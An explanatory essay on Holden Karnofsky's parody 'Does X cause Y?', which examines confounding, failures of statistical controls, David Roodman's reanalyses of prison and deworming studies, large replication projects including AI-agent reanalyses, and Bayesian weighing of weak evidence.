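# Karnofsky's "Does X cause Y?" and how in-depth evidence reviews weaken causal claims

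## What the post argues and why it sets most studies aside

*Does X cause Y?*, subtitled "An in-depth evidence review", is a 2021 essay by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes. It parodies in-depth reviews, which try to settle a causal question by reading the original studies closely, and rerunning them where possible, instead of trusting summaries. Karnofsky pretends to have finished such a review and then forgotten what it was about. X might have been preschool, eating fish while pregnant, the Paleo diet, lead exposure, democracy or free trade. Y might have been adult IQ, weight loss, violent crime or GDP per capita. He says it doesn't matter, because almost any pair from those lists would produce the same review. In *About (+highlights)*, a later guide to the blog, he still describes the essay as correct for most pairs that a person might try to research.

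Karnofsky modeled the parody on real evidence reviews, which he lists in an appendix. They include most of the reviews by GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded, especially its review of deworming (treating children en masse for intestinal worms). David Roodman, an economist, wrote several others, on foreign aid, microfinance and whether prison growth cuts crime. The rest are reviews on the blog Slate Star Codex and informal ones that Karnofsky did for purposes such as personal medical decisions. He writes that most of these reviews end in the same frustrating ambiguity as the parody.

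Without the jokes, the argument runs like this:

1. Most studies of whether X causes Y only compare people or countries that already differ in X, and such comparisons teach little.
2. Between one and five studies do better, but each becomes more confusing the more closely one looks.
3. These better studies contradict one another, and only an implausibly complicated theory would reconcile them.

Karnofsky concludes that a diligent reader ends up believing roughly what they would have believed without any research. His mock verdict is that X does cause Y, "because it intuitively seems like it would."

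Karnofsky allows that some reviews reach a clearer answer, and he credits actual randomization and extreme thoroughness for this. He says he becomes a bit more dogmatic about randomization every year, and given two studies with drawbacks, he would rather have the randomized one. His example of thoroughness is Roodman's attempt to reconstruct the data and code of key studies on prisons. Such work can discredit some studies outright, and the remaining studies tend to agree with each other more. The post's claim is therefore about a typical research literature, and it implies that answers should be clearer where randomized trials exist or where somebody has redone the calculations.

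### Who commissions such reviews

Karnofsky came to this kind of reading through his work in philanthropy. By his own account in Cold Takes' *About* (2021), he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy and a co-founder of GiveWell in July 2021. GiveWell looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, and reports having directed $397 million in a single recent year. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has directed more than $4 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If either organisation is wrong about whether X causes Y, it may pay for something that does not work or pass over something that does, so a few months of reading is a small effort compared with the money at stake. Waiting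 for more evidence can also be a mistake. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that the funder identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 and then acted too slowly, partly because it chose to wait for more research. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky had joined the AI company Anthropic that January as a member of its technical staff, Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. He works there on the design of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments for managing the risks of AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

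### How studies try to isolate a cause

An observational study compares people or places that differ in X without anyone having assigned it. Such studies are vulnerable to confounders, which are third factors that influence both X and Y and so cause them to be correlated even if X has no effect on Y. Researchers try to control for a confounder by using regression, a statistical method, to estimate the link between X and Y among cases that are alike on that factor.

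Other designs address the problem through how X is distributed. In a natural experiment, an event or rule that researchers did not plan spreads X almost at random. Karnofsky mentions the surge of emigration after Fidel Castro suddenly allowed Cubans to leave, and John Rockefeller's decision to pay for a campaign against hookworm. In a randomized trial, researchers assign X at random, so the groups with and without it have about the same proportions of rich and poor families, careful and careless ones, and even families that differ in ways nobody thought to measure.

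Karnofsky throws out some studies for cruder faults, such as samples of 20 people, diets that researchers tracked for two weeks, and intelligence tests on children under five. But by far the most common reason is that a study is observational and simple, meaning it only reports that people or countries with more X also have more Y.

### Why confounding is so common

People with one advantage tend to have others. Children at better schools, for example, tend to come from better-off families, so the school may not be why they earn more as adults. This problem is well known, but Karnofsky adds that belief in X among educated people is itself a source of confounding. His example is eating fish during pregnancy. More educated families tend to eat more fish, which makes it harder to tell whether the fish is good for the baby.

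It is worth following that example a little further. Suppose a rumour spreads that fish helps a baby's brain, and suppose it is false. The parents most likely to hear it and act on it are those who read health news, and they will also be doing a dozen other things for the child. The next survey will show a stronger link between fish and test scores than the last one did, although fish still does nothing. A popular theory can in this way manufacture its own support. The error also has a direction, towards whatever educated people already think, so piling up more surveys does not average it away. Two hundred studies with the same flaw will agree with one another. (Confounding can also push the other way. Sick people take more medicine, which makes medicine look harmful.)

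*Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, an essay on gwern.net, offers a more general explanation. If A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. People tend to assume that two of the three possibilities are causal, but the three are not equally likely. Ten variables make 45 possible pairs, and forty make 780. In a dense web of causes, almost any pair will be connected indirectly through shared causes, while only a few will be connected directly. This imbalance presumably worsens as the web grows, though the essay acknowledges that this last step is unproven. The argument is a decent reason to start out sceptical of any given correlation, but it doesn't show which ones are not causal.

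### Why controlling for a factor often fails

Karnofsky doubts that the usual answer to this problem, controlling for income, education and other factors, is reliable. He tries to explain how regression does this, gives up half-jokingly, and says that the method rests on subtle assumptions and "can break in all kinds of weird ways." Simple arithmetic is enough to show one of these failures.

Let Z be family advantage, with a variance of 1. Let X, the amount of fish a mother eats during pregnancy, equal Z plus random noise that also has a variance of 1. Let Y, the child's later test score, equal Z plus separate noise, so that X has no effect on Y. Regressing Y on X alone gives an estimated effect equal to the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, because X and Y share only Z, and the variance of X is 2, so each extra unit of fish appears to raise the score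 by 0.50.

The next step is to control for family advantage, Z. Studies can't measure advantage directly, so they use a stand-in such as reported income. If this measure, W, equals Z plus an error whose variance is again 1, the regression coefficients, a for X and b for W, satisfy 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, so both are one third. They are equal because X and W are equally noisy indicators of Z, which is missing from the data. Controlling for W reduces the false effect of fish only from 0.50 to 0.33, so a paper could truthfully report that the link remained after controlling for family background.

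The estimate falls to 0 only if Z is measured perfectly. Otherwise, its size depends on the measure's reliability, which is the share of the measure's variance that reflects what it is meant to measure rather than error. If W has reliability r, the false effect in this example is (1 − r)/(2 − r).

| What the regression controls for | Reliability | False effect of X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.50 |
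| A weak measure of Z | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| The measure W above | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| A good measure of Z | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Z itself | 1.0 | 0 |

A bigger sample does not help, because the estimates converge to these values as the data grow. More data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the noise in Y also has a variance of 1, the false estimate of 0.33 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero in a study of 100 families, and about 35 in a study of 10,000.

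Karnofsky links to a PLOS ONE article for a technical account of the pitfalls, almost certainly Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They simulated 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths rise together because heat drives both. The correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed it (−0.02). Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33 that was easily statistically significant. When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times with these ratings as the control, the correlation was significant 92% of the time.

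A significance test should give a false positive 5% of the time. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that with 30,000 people, modest correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally accept, the rate is 25%. At a reliability of 0.4, about that of a single questionnaire item, it is 76%. False positives are most common when reliability is roughly 0.3 to 0.7, because measures are then good enough to detect an association but too poor to attribute it to the right cause. Westfall and Yarkoni propose using models that account for measurement error, which ordinary regression cannot do, but these models require assumptions of their own.

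And all of this concerns a confounder that somebody thought of and measured. One that nobody measured stays in the estimate at full strength.

Regressions also go wrong in cases where the right answer is known from other sources. Karnofsky, in *Phil Birnbaum's "bad regression" puzzles*, collected examples from a sports statistics blog. One concerns two measures of batting in baseball, on-base percentage and slugging percentage. Analysts know separately how much each is worth to a team, yet when team performance is regressed on both, the ratio of the coefficients is quite wrong. Karnofsky thinks the problem is very general and undermines the practice of reading a regression coefficient as the size of an effect. The practice may persist partly because it is so common. Dynomight (2022), in *Why "controlling for a variable" doesn't (usually) work*, compared it to a cathedral, which seems like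 evidence for God because people would have been mad to build it otherwise.

### How often observational studies get it right

None of this tells us how often observational studies are wrong in practice, and here the post has a case to answer.

One complaint about the post's tone is that Karnofsky writes as if his own bafflement counted against regression, when failing to follow a method is no reason to dismiss it. This barely weakens his case against ordinary controls, since the arithmetic above holds whether or not anyone finds regression intuitive. The complaint applies more strongly to his treatment of cleverer studies, which use a complex mathematical technique to isolate the effect of X. He says only that he can't really follow them and guesses that they contain a lot of weird assumptions. Someone needs to check a guess like that, as Roodman did with the prison studies. Karnofsky also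 exaggerates when he says that none of the observational studies discuss the pitfalls of controls. Epidemiologists use the term "residual confounding" for what measurement error leaves behind, and Westfall and Yarkoni cite their long discussion of it.

Smoking is a harder case for him. Nobody could assign people to smoke for decades, so scientists established that cigarettes cause lung cancer largely from observational studies. They could do this because the effect was so large. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out in 1959 that if smokers get lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, and some hidden trait explains the whole difference, then the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers, and it is very hard to think of such a trait. If a food is associated with a 20% higher risk, the trait only has to be 1.2 times as common among people who eat it, such as 60%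 compared with 50%. Differences in schooling or income are often that large. The smoking case therefore refutes a blanket rule against observational evidence, but it does little to support studies of diet, preschool or micronutrients, where the claimed effects are usually small.

The most direct test is to compare the answers to questions that both kinds of study have addressed. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025) did this for 64 matched pairs in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*. (A cohort study is an observational study that follows a group of people over time.) For each of the 54 pairs with a yes-or-no outcome, such as developing cancer, they divided the trial's risk ratio by the cohort study's, so a result of 1 means the two agree. The average was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10). Of all 64 pairs, they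 judged 53 to be in high agreement.

This is evidence against the post. If health-conscious people routinely made useless foods and supplements look beneficial, the cohorts should have shown more benefit than the trials, with an average ratio above 1. The average in this sample was not above 1, even though the reviewers rated more than half of the cohort studies as being at high or very high risk of bias, mostly for poor control of confounders. Other comparisons have found similar results. A 2024 Cochrane review across medical research, cited by Stadelmaier and colleagues, found an average ratio of 1.09.

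But large errors can cancel out to give an average near 1, so the average doesn't show how far off the result for one food might be. For a new pair, the prediction interval runs from 0.64 to 1.56. So if a cohort study links a food to a 15% lower risk, the matching trial could plausibly show anything from a 46% lower risk to a 33% higher one.

A pair counted as agreeing, and so fell into the group of 53, if the difference between its trial and cohort results was not statistically significant. Pairs with a small trial meet that criterion easily because the trial's result is imprecise. The median trial had 2,342 participants, against 29,361 for the median cohort. Direction is a stricter check, and the two designs pointed the same way in only 32 of the 54 pairs. Since 38 of the trials and 40 of the cohorts leaned towards benefit, pairing them at random would also have produced about 32 matches.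 Many of the true effects are probably close to zero, so that the sign is luck in both designs. In that case the agreement mostly reflects both designs finding little effect, which is reassuring about cohort studies in general but doesn't help decide whether a particular small association is real.

The choice of pairs also favoured agreement. Stadelmaier and colleagues excluded comparisons in which the trial tested a supplement and the cohort measured the same nutrient in food. That is sensible for judging study designs, but readers of nutrition research often meet this mismatch. When the six trials at lowest risk of bias were compared with cohorts with only "some concerns", the ratio rose to 1.27, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.64. That increase would fit Karnofsky's view, but it disappeared when low-risk trials were compared with cohorts at higher risk of bias, where the ratio was 1.00.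 The two figures come from only six and ten pairs, so neither is strong evidence.

In other cases, observational studies got the answer wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they suggested that hydroxychloroquine might help patients, and media and politicians amplified the suggestion. Large randomized trials, including RECOVERY, then found no benefit, as *On connecting too many dots* recounts. In an older example, Fraker and Maynard (1987) tested statistical controls by comparing standard regression estimates for a government jobs scheme with randomized results. According to the summary in *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, none of 12 regression estimates came reasonably close to the randomized result for one programme, and 4 of 12 did for another. Many of the inaccurate estimates were statistically significant.

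Single cases are weak evidence about rates, and hydroxychloroquine is famous partly because it went wrong. Still, these cases and the nutrition pairs together suggest a milder rule than discarding most of the studies. A very large effect can be credible without a trial, and so can the results of some studies that closely copy a trial's design. Stadelmaier and colleagues cite a 2023 project in which Wang and colleagues used healthcare databases to imitate trials of medicines. Their conclusions mostly matched those of the trials, especially when the imitation was close. But most of the studies Karnofsky considers are more like ordinary surveys with a few controls, and if such a study reports a modest effect and there is no trial to compare it with, the reader cannot tell whether the result is right.

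## What close checking does to the best studies

A few natural experiments and randomized trials remain after the simple comparisons are set aside. Karnofsky's second premise is that these studies become more confusing the more closely one looks. The premise rests on a kind of work that *Minimal-trust investigations* describes as the activity that has most formed his thinking. The investigator stops relying on other people's judgement about one narrow question and studies it until they can keep up with experts on it. For a claim in medicine or social science, the investigator reads the original studies closely, lists the ways each could mislead, and investigates each possibility separately, often by looking for details that the papers leave out. This takes so long that Karnofsky still bases 99% of his beliefs on trust.

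GiveWell's investigation of whether insecticide-treated bednets prevent malaria largely supported the accepted view, an outcome Karnofsky calls the exception. However, the trials were old, and their staff had worked unusually hard to get people to use the nets.

### Does prison reduce crime?

Open Philanthropy was already funding campaigns to shrink the US prison population when it asked David Roodman to find out whether their success would raise crime. If fewer prisoners meant much more crime, the harm could outweigh the money saved and the freedom gained. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Roodman (2017) admits that it may seem strange to start a programme while questioning its basis, but he answers that funders always act on incomplete information and can keep gathering more as they go.

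*The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017) reviewed about three dozen studies. Roodman included only randomized experiments and strong natural experiments, so all of them belonged to Karnofsky's better class. He obtained or rebuilt the data and code for eight. Seven of the eight had significant problems, and four needed a major reinterpretation. Other researchers told him they had lost their code, couldn't share because of confidentiality rules, or had more pressing work. Roodman saw no reason to think the studies he couldn't rerun were any more reliable.

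Prison can affect crime before, during and after a sentence. The threat of prison may discourage people from committing crimes (deterrence). During the sentence, prisoners can't commit crimes outside (incapacitation). Prison may also change how people behave after release, and Roodman calls these changes aftereffects.

Two of the deterrence studies he could rerun implied that making sentences 10% longer cuts crime by about 1%. After rerunning them, he doubted even that small effect.

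**Incapacitation.** All six studies found that people who avoid prison or leave early commit detectable extra crime, and this finding held up better under Roodman's scrutiny. In 2011 California began locking up fewer people convicted of less serious offences. Roodman (2017, *Incapacitation*) estimates that each year of imprisonment this avoided led to 1.5 more burglaries, 1.2 more vehicle thefts and 4.0 more other thefts, with essentially no change in violent crime.

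Even here, one method gave confusing results. It compared California with a weighted blend of other states, and its estimate swung widely depending on how much of Nevada was in the blend. Crime had started rising in Nevada too, just after California's reform. Nevada was a good comparison if something was driving up crime across the region, but a bad one if Californians who would otherwise have been in prison were crossing the border to steal. Roodman couldn't tell which was happening. He accepted the estimate partly because a weaker comparison, between counties within California, gave about the same result.

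*Aftereffects* (Roodman 2017) covers 15 studies. In eight, more or harsher prison time led to more crime later, in six it led to less, and one study was neutral. Two of the six come from Georgia, where prisoners whom the parole board held longer were less likely to return to prison within three years of release. But people released early spend more of those three years on parole, and a parolee can go back to prison for failing a drug test. When Roodman tried to remove this bias, the apparent benefit of longer stays disappeared, though he may have over-corrected.

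Some researchers measured incapacitation and aftereffects together by following defendants from the day of the judge's decision. Donald Green and Daniel Winik did this for about 1,000 drug defendants in Washington, DC, whom the court had assigned to judges more or less arbitrarily. Defendants assigned to tougher judges were at least as likely to be rearrested within four years, even though they spent more of that time locked up. Four of five such studies found that added crime after release at least cancelled out the crime that prison had prevented.

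Roodman's best estimate is that imprisoning somewhat more or fewer people in the United States has about zero net effect on crime outside prison. He doesn't claim that the country could empty its prisons without consequence.

### How one finding came apart

In *Deterrence Is De Minimis* (2017), Roodman describes rerunning Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's study of California's "Three Strikes" law. Under this 1994 law, a person with two strikes (convictions for serious or violent felonies) faced 25 years to life for any further felony. Helland and Tabarrok compared two groups of released prisoners who had each been tried twice for such crimes. One group had two strikes, while the other had only one because one of each person's trials had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. Helland and Tabarrok argued that this difference was largely due to luck, such as a lenient judge or a weak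 witness. The group with two strikes had a rearrest rate about 15% lower, which looked like deterrence.

At first Roodman accepted this. When he later needed separate figures for each type of crime, because preventing a murder is worth more than preventing a theft, Tabarrok sent him the data and code. Roodman reproduced the main result but found that an apparent error in the paper's table of group characteristics had obscured a difference between the groups. The two-strikers had averaged 7.57 arrests before the study and the one-strikers 8.53. A comparison of many traits will turn up a few such gaps by chance, so Roodman tested all the traits together and found that mismatches that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Perhaps the two-strikers had fewer arrests afterwards because they already tended to be arrested less.

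Next he split the results by crime. Drug arrests were 31% lower among the two-strikers, but arrests for the main violent and property crimes were only 0.3% lower. The threat of life in prison seems unlikely to deter drug dealing but not burglary. A more plausible explanation is that the two-strikers had been less involved with drugs all along, as their earlier arrest records suggest.

This removes a reason to believe in deterrence, but it doesn't show that there was no deterrence. The 0.3% figure has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 20%, a range that includes the original 15%. Tabarrok (2017), in *The Roodman Replication*, replied that the paper had replicated apart from one error in a table, and that he didn't agree with all of Roodman's conclusions. He also praised the project and confirmed that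 Roodman had been tougher than the journal's reviewers. One passage of Roodman's full report mistakenly swaps the two arrest figures, which would turn the imbalance into an argument for deterrence, but his table and the later post give them correctly.

Another Three Strikes study, by Radha Iyengar, failed because of an error that anyone could have found by reading the law. Iyengar assumed that any felony after a first strike would count as a second, so someone who committed a burglary and then a theft would have two strikes, while someone who committed the theft first would have one. Under the law, only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, so both people would have one.

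The other deterrence study Roodman reran, by David Abrams, found that gun robberies fell after states lengthened sentences for crimes involving guns. Abrams used crime counts that police forces send to the FBI voluntarily, in which a zero can mean either no crimes or no report. Roodman filled the gaps differently and raised the share of the population covered from 40% to 80%. The fall no longer stood out clearly from the trend before the laws.

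Changes in who gets counted may also explain a dispute about the Cubans who came to Miami in 1980, one of the natural experiments Karnofsky mentions. David Card found in 1990 that their arrival had no visible effect on the wages of low-skilled workers. George Borjas later looked only at non-Hispanic men who had not finished high school, and found that their wages fell steeply. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt then pointed out that the government's survey began including more low-skilled Black men at about the same time, and that these men earned less on average. Suppose white men in this group earn $10 an hour and Black men $7. If the sample goes from half Black to 80% Black, the average falls from $8.50 to $7.60, or 11%, without anyone taking a pay cut. Borjas answered that wages still fell after adjusting for race, so the dispute isn't over, but a shift in survey coverage can clearly create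 a false result.

### Was the reviewer biased?

All four studies that Roodman substantially reinterpreted had originally found that prison reduces crime. One would expect this if he had been harder on results inconvenient for his employer, a funder of prison reform. Roodman concedes that he may have scrutinized such studies disproportionately, though he thinks his strongest bias is a contrarian scepticism towards statistics on every side. He requested data for all the modern US studies he had not yet reconstructed, but received no more, and he published his own code. He also accepted that incapacitation is real, which was the finding least welcome to his employer.

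Roodman also worked out what a devil's advocate would say. This critic accepts the mild deterrence, keeps the incapacitation estimate and relies on one of the Georgia studies for aftereffects, so that fewer prisoners means more crime. Roodman estimates that the extra crime would cost between $22,000 and $92,000 for each year of imprisonment avoided. The benefits would be about $92,000, so even the worst case roughly breaks even. But more than half of that benefit is the $50,000 he assigns to a year of liberty, so a reader who values prisoners' freedom less will get a different answer.

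I think the more serious weakness is that he could rerun only one of the studies behind the claim that later crime cancels out incapacitation. That study, by Green and Winik, had weak evidence that longer sentences raised rearrests on balance (p = 0.125 in a one-sided test). He was not given the data for the similar studies in Chicago, Houston and Pennsylvania.

Later research has not settled this point. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending*, a 2021 meta-analysis of 116 studies, found that custody has no effect on reoffending, or slightly increases it, compared with sentences such as probation. That counts against the idea that prison usually reforms people. But if the aftereffects are zero, prison still reduces crime overall, because it prevents crimes during the sentence. Roodman's estimate of zero net effect on crime requires aftereffects harmful enough to cancel that reduction.

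The effect of prison also depends on the alternative. The Scottish Government (2025) found firmer evidence than it had ten years earlier that community sentences can be more effective than short prison terms. In a presentation, the economist Jennifer Doleac described a study from New South Wales in which offenders whose judges happened to favour electronic monitoring committed 40% fewer offences over ten years than those sent to prison. This is evidence for monitoring, but weaker evidence for simply releasing people.

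In *Prison And Crime*, Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex compared Roodman's review with two others, one from a group that favours tougher sentencing and one he treated as neutral. He thought Roodman's was among the most careful reviews he had seen on any topic, but still read it as the case for one side. He concluded from the deterrence studies that an extra year on a sentence deters about 1% of crime, and that incapacitation matters far more. So there is reasonable agreement that longer sentences deter little, but the balance between incapacitation and aftereffects is still in dispute.

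### How typical are these problems?

Eight studies on one subject can't show how often published results fail under close checking. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, that leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. Teams of researchers first checked whether the original data and code produced the published numbers, and found that they did for more than 85% of claims. The teams then tested robustness, the degree to which a result survives reasonable changes in how the same data are analysed, such as dropping outliers, adding a control or measuring the outcome differently.

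Of the originally statistically significant estimates, 72% stayed significant with the same sign. The median reanalysed effect was 99% of the published size. Only three articles lost all their significant results. The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, but many of the errors did not affect the conclusions.

These results are milder than Karnofsky's post suggests. Rerunning a randomly chosen article from this sample would usually give about the same answer. The sample makes the field look more reliable than it is, though, because these journals require authors to share data and most of them employ an editor to check it. Brodeur and colleagues describe their figures as a possible "optimistic upper bound." More experienced teams also found lower robustness, presumably because they knew where to look, so the 72% would probably have been lower if every team had been as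 experienced.

The teams were also asking an easier question than Roodman was. In most of their checks, they accepted a study's main comparison and varied the analysis around it. Roodman's most damaging discoveries were that the comparison itself was flawed, because the two groups of prisoners had differed from the start or because early release had made people subject to parole rules. Effort is probably not the main reason the results differed, since the teams spent an average of 13 working days on an article and Roodman typically spent weeks on a study.

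Robustness checks on the same data therefore can't rule out confounding. The false effect of fish would remain even if a team dropped the outliers, took logarithms and swapped one measure of income for another. The median of 99% shows that the published numbers are mostly what the data yield, but not that X caused Y.

### Reanalysis by AI systems

Until recently, checking a whole literature this way took too much work. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run code. The study covered 324 finance and accounting papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, such as a trial of looser rules on short selling.

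For each paper, the agents rebuilt the data where necessary and tried to reproduce the main estimate. One agent then listed the choices the researchers could have made differently. The median paper had 26 such choices. Before any agent had estimated an alternative, another agent threw out invalid options and selected the four to eight choices that seemed to matter most. The agents then ran every combination of the remaining options, typically 192 per paper, while other agents checked the work.

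Among papers that reported an effect in a particular direction, they reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, 68% of the combinations kept the published direction, but only 25% kept it with a p-value below 0.10.

These figures measure something different from the human teams' 72%, which looks far better. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers. They reproduced 15 of 18 estimates with those materials and 39% without them, so many of the failures may come from missing files rather than wrong results. The agents also changed several important choices at once. Among the estimates they had reproduced, the paper's own analysis passed their test 81% of the time, compared with 64% for analyses with one choice changed and 47% for those with three or more. Gao and Xiao add that even a true effect can lose significance when an alternative analysis adds noise, so no study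 should have to pass every version.

If X had no effect in any of these papers, about 5% of the combinations should have passed by chance, and 25% is well above that. But the original researchers had searched the same data, and journals prefer significant results, so some of the excess would appear even if none of the effects were real.

A companion paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), used ten studies from a management journal that came with replication files. This time the agents reproduced all the original estimates, but the share of valid analyses in which the main conclusion held still ranged from zero to 78%. Five of the ten papers had claimed a robustness that their own data did not support. The work cost tens of dollars per paper.

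AI analysts also disagreed with one another when 150 agents independently tested the same six hypotheses on the same stock market data. Their answers differed because they made different choices about the analysis, of the same kinds that divide human researchers. Written reviews from other agents barely narrowed the spread of answers. Seeing the five top-rated reports narrowed it a great deal, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. A single AI reanalysis therefore adds only one more opinion about how to analyse the data.

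If a study's underlying comparison is flawed, all 192 versions of the study will also have that flaw. The agents can catch some of these flaws. In one of the ten management papers, the decisive check was whether the supposed effect appeared before its supposed cause. But nothing in the published results pointed to the problem with parole in Georgia, and spotting it took someone who thought about how people end up back in prison.

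## What to believe when the evidence stays unclear

The parody ends with Karnofsky declaring that X causes Y because it seems like it would. This is more defensible as advice about priors than as literal advice to ignore the research. On this reading, people should start from a prior, their best estimate before seeing a study, and adjust it according to how reliable each study is. If every study of X is weak, their estimate will change little, but a strong study would have changed it a lot.

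### Weighing a study against a prior

A standard formula in Bayesian statistics does this weighing. It assumes that the reader's initial uncertainty and the study's error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve):

best guess = w × study estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the study's error)

The weight w is one half if the study's error has the same standard deviation as the reader's initial uncertainty, and one fifth if the error's standard deviation is twice as large. The error includes more than sampling error, so w falls if the reader suspects an unmeasured confounder, even if the study has a million participants.

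Karnofsky argued for this approach ten years before the parody, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples was a beer-rating website that gives every beer ten imaginary reviews as a prior, each at the average rating of 3.66 stars out of 5. One five-star review raises a new beer's rating only to 3.78, while a hundred raise it to 4.88.

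Karnofsky was arguing against donors who ranked charities by rough calculations taken at face value. Some of them cut their estimates to a tenth or a fifth to be safe, but he objected that the right cut depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far the estimate is from the prior. Suppose the prior is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims an effect of size X with an error that is also X. The best guess is then X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.10 for a claim of 10 and only 0.01 for a claim of 100. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting towards a prior but said a bell curve is the wrong shape for some extreme claims.

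### The Kenyan deworming trial

One of the calculations Karnofsky criticised in 2011 was used to argue for donating to Deworm the World, a programme that helps governments treat schoolchildren for intestinal worms. GiveWell has supported the programme since 2014, largely because of one experiment.

Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer divided 75 schools in Busia, Kenya, into three groups. One group began deworming in 1998, another in 1999, and the last only after the experiment ended in 2000. Attendance rose in the treated schools, but test scores did not. Researchers later tracked down the former pupils. After ten years, those who had received an average of 2.4 extra years of treatment earned 31% more in wages, according to Roodman's GiveWell review of the trial, *Why I mostly believe in Worms* (2016). *Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* reports that after twenty years their consumption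 was 14% higher and their hourly earnings 13% higher, with most of the gains among men and older participants.

These estimates are imprecise. Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues, who reviewed deworming for the charity evaluator SoGive, give p-values of 0.297 for earnings and 0.058 for consumption.

GiveWell pools the follow-ups at 10, 15 and 20 years into a single gain of about 10.9%. In 2023 its researcher Alex Cohen said that GiveWell's prior was about 1% and that its best guess, after taking the trial into account, was about 1.4%. GiveWell divides the best guess by the measured effect to get what it calls a replicability adjustment. The result is 1.4/10.9, or 13%, which is the share of the reported effect that GiveWell would expect from a perfect repeat of the trial under the same conditions.

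The formula implies a weight on the trial of about 4%, not this 13%. GiveWell would have guessed 1% without the trial, so the trial added only 0.4 points, and w = (1.4 − 1)/(10.9 − 1). This weight is a reconstruction, because GiveWell describes its updating as informal and mixes calculation with qualitative judgement.

The ratio of the best guess to the study's estimate also changes with the size of that estimate, while the weight on the study stays the same. In an example Cohen gave elsewhere, the prior is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a study with a standard error of 1 finds an effect of 10. The best guess is about 1.1, or 11% of the study's estimate. If the study had found 5 instead, the best guess would be about 0.8, or 16% of the estimate. The weight on the study is 6% in both cases.

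### What randomization secures

At a conference in 2008, the economist Angus Deaton attacked the growing enthusiasm for randomized trials. He suggested that two of the movement's leaders toss a coin and jump out of an aeroplane, with only the winner wearing a parachute. He also pointed out that the researchers in the movement's most famous experiment, in Busia, had not drawn lots. He believed they had assigned schools from an alphabetical list.

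Roodman, who had been in the audience, found that the procedure was potentially worse than that. The list sorted schools by local area and then by enrolment, and the researchers assigned them in rotation to groups 1, 2 and 3. If every area had contained three schools, the smallest would always have gone into group 1. But there were eight areas with between four and fifteen schools each, so the rotation mixed large and small schools fairly well.

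The groups still differed somewhat before treatment. Five of 42 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. But children in the first group to receive treatment started out sicker, which should have made deworming look less effective. Roodman also looked up new facts about the schools, such as their elevation, and found little sign of imbalance.

Better evidence came from 2001, when the researchers did randomize, charging families for the pills in half of the 50 schools that already had deworming. The number of children taking the pills fell by 80% in the schools that charged, and children there later had 14% lower wage earnings (p = 0.08), roughly what the original result would predict. The two experiments implied effects in the same direction on 23 of 30 outcomes, which Roodman calculates would happen by chance once in 383 times. That figure overstates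 the strength of the evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent, when a person's earnings, working hours and schooling are related. Even so, Roodman ended up more confident in the trial than when he started, whereas in the parody good studies become more confusing under scrutiny.

Drawing lots would have ensured that any initial differences between the groups were due to chance, which a standard error can account for, but it would not have guaranteed that these 75 schools were balanced. It also would not have separated the effect of the pills from the effects of the hygiene lessons that treated schools received, or of the children knowing they were being treated. Roodman cites research in which trials without double-blinding exaggerated effects by 22% on average. A similar exaggeration here would matter, but it would be small next to the 87% that GiveWell already removes.

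Lewit-Mendes and colleagues raise the possibility that dewormed children grew up to win better jobs that other people would otherwise have had. Even a perfect trial of this kind could miss this. If 100 good jobs go to treated workers instead of untreated ones, the trial shows a large gain even though the town has no more good jobs than before. Mainly for this reason, Lewit-Mendes and colleagues would keep only 7.2% of the measured effect, compared with GiveWell's 13%.

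### Carrying the result beyond Busia

GiveWell's 13% applies only to a repeat of the experiment in Busia. Generalizing the result to other places and times requires a separate discount. In Busia, 94% of the children tested had at least one kind of worm, and severe floods in 1997–98 may have helped the worms spread. In GiveWell's *How thin the reed?* (2017), Roodman compared Busia with the areas where Deworm the World was working. Hookworm infected 24% of children in those areas, compared with 81% in Busia, and the average intensity was 115 eggs per gram of stool, compared with 568.

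He recommends scaling the benefit by the intensity of infection, because serious infections disappear faster than mild ones as prevalence falls. He estimates that a place with half of Busia's hookworm prevalence would have almost no serious cases. Within Busia, the earnings gains were concentrated in low-lying schools, where more children had heavy infections. This pattern supports the trial, since there is no obvious reason why a flaw in the assignment of schools would matter only where worms were common. But it suggests that deworming may do very little where heavy infections are rare.

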